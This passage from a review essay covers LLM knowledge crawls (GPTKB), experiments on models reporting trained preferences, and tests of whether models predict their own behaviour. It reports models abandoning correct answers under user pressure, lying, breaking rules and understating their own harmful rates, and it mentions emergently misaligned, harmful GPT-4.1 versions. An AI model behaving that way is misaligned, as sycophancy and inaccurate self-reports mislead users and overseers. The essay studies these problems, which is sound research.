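With SP-LIME, the reader still has to generalize from the chosen cases, and those cases can't show a behavior that was missing from the larger set of explained cases. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended text, where the features that matter may be claims the model recalls rather than words in the input.

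### Crawling through what a model can state

Microtheories start with questions that people wrote, so they can only capture knowledge needed to answer those questions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to ordinary benchmarks in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. With their project, GPTKB, they try to record everything a model can state about named people, places and things.

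They began by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about a single person, the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model answered in *triples* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush – affiliation – MIT". The system then asked for facts about MIT and every other name it had found, and repeated this for ten rounds. After 27 hours and $3,500, including trial runs, it had 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. Some contained kinds of facts that existing databases hardly cover, such as people's hobbies.

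A year later, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) described a similar crawl of the larger model GPT-4.1, which cost $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a step that works out which entity each name refers to, so that facts about the city of Munich no longer get mixed up with facts about the film *Munich*. Reported accuracy rose with each version.

| Version | Triples | Entities | True | Plausible | Who judged |
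|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% | 61% | A language model |
| 1.5 (2025) | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% | 5.5% | A language model |
| 2.0 (2026) | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% | 2.5% | People |

In each case, the judges checked a random sample against web search results. The figures aren't directly comparable, and part of the latest rise comes from how the triples were presented. In version 2.0, judges also saw a description of the subject, so they knew, for example, which Munich was meant. A language model rated 92.8 percent of the triples true with the description and 80 percent without it. The lower figure is not far above the one for version 1.5.

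*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) used version 1.5 of GPTKB to look for patterns no single explanation could reveal. If one person is married to another, the reverse is also true, but GPTKB contained both directions for only 16 percent of its marriages. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing reverse facts, it gave the right spouse only 9 times, a wrong name 78 times and no name 13 times. So most of these gaps came from the model, not from an incomplete crawl.

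They contrast the 75 percent accuracy with GPT-4.1's 90.2 percent on MMLU, and conclude that benchmarks overstate what the model knows. The gap is partly due to the format. MMLU questions are multiple choice, with four options, while in the crawl the model has to come up with facts about obscure people itself, and a wrong detail about one of them counts as much as a wrong detail about Einstein.

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that a crawl is more reliable than asking a model what it knows. When they asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or more women, it answered more men. They call this false because GPTKB records 1.16 women for every man. But GPTKB gives a gender for only about 22 percent of the people in it. They suggest that the model outputs a person's gender mainly when it is relevant to why that person is notable. The other 78 percent could easily be mostly men, so ChatGPT may have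 been right.

That example shows a general limit of the method. A crawl records what a model outputs in response to one prompt, which isn't the same as the knowledge it contains. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that the first GPTKB came from a single run in one language. When GPTKB's creators asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the replies had about 21 triples and 32 had about 38. Two replies from the first group shared, on average, about two-thirds of their triples word for word. The creators therefore say their method gives a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

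GPTKB would also miss most of what a microtheory is meant to provide. The crawl queries the model only about named entities, because early versions that followed every term drifted into collecting translations and word meanings. It would therefore query the model about Vannevar Bush but not about metal, and isn't suited to recording general facts such as "metals conduct electricity". It also doesn't test whether the model uses the triples to answer questions. But it doesn't depend on a list of correct answers, so it is much more likely to include the model's false beliefs.

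*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) comes closer to the aim of a microtheory by letting users choose a model, a topic and a starting entity, then watch the crawl build a database. This makes it practical to compare several models on one subject. The result is still a collection of facts about entities, so a reader would have to find the principles in it.

### Asking a model for its general policy

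Asking a model how it usually decides would be much simpler, but it is hard to know whether the reply describes that model, since it was trained on a great deal of text about how people and AI systems make decisions. Researchers can address this by giving the model a new tendency and checking whether the model reports it.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices that never described the tendency in words. When asked about themselves in a new conversation, the models could say which tendency they had.

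Plunkett and colleagues wanted more detailed reports. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Each option's value is

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are its attributes, such as ceiling height, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models had learned from 50 new choices per character, and separately asked the models to report them.

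| Comparison with the weights actually used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would mean the reports rose and fell exactly in line with the weights. Common sense can't explain the results, because if the weights had been obvious, the original models in the first row would have guessed them just as well. The models also made their choices in separate conversations, so they couldn't look back at those choices when reporting their weights. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the real ones.

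For 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, the further training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues take this as evidence that training also improves reports of a model's ordinary preferences. But these weights weren't random. If a model both chooses and reports according to what most people would want in a condo, its reports will match its choices even if they aren't based on them. Training could simply have taught the model to express common sense as numbers between −100 and 100.

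Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models look inward. Training a model to act in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made a model describe itself as a risk-taker in every response by adding just one vector to its activations. With another vector, a model said in up to 87 percent of responses that it writes insecure code. The vectors for the two tendencies were almost unrelated, so the experiment found no general ability to report on oneself. A vector that pushes a model toward "risk" could produce both the risky choice and the word "risky" in a self-description, without either depending on the other.

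The same caution applies to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). Versions of GPT-4.1 that had become harmful through training rated themselves as more harmful than either the original model or versions retrained to reverse the change rated themselves. The ratings were informative, whatever produced them, but they tracked a large change the researchers had made on purpose.

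### Does the report describe this model or models in general?

Most of what we want to know about a model was not deliberately trained into it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine sets of tasks about behavior such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way in different situations, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates.

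| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
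| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. This comparison is fairer than the one with other models' answers, because those were averaged, and an average of many answers has less random error than one answer.

The low figure in the first row is partly due to models predicting that they would never behave this way. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time in every subject, which gives no information about where it is more likely to do so. On the tasks where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user who wants to know how a model will behave may therefore get a better prediction by asking it about AI agents in general.

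On tests of whether models follow a company's rules while using its software, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so there was something for the models to know about themselves. Yet self-reports based on a description were almost useless there too, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08. These tasks involve long interactions that are hard to forecast from the opening, so a lack of self-knowledge only partly explains the failure.

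Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report something different, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. A model can use its weight for ceiling height every time it compares two condos, so that weight may affect its activations whenever it processes text about condos. How often it gives in to users, by contrast, is a pattern across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model computes such a rate, so the model has none to report. They didn't test this interpretation by looking inside the models.

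Training a model on records of its own behavior improved its predictions of that behavior, but only for the kind of question it was trained on. The training also changed the behavior, so the model partly learned to describe an earlier version of itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had somewhat more success with questions such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer. Training raised overall scores in three model families and somewhat improved performance on tasks that weren't in the training. The researchers caution that the models may have become better at predicting behavior as an outside observer would, without any special access to how they produce their answers.
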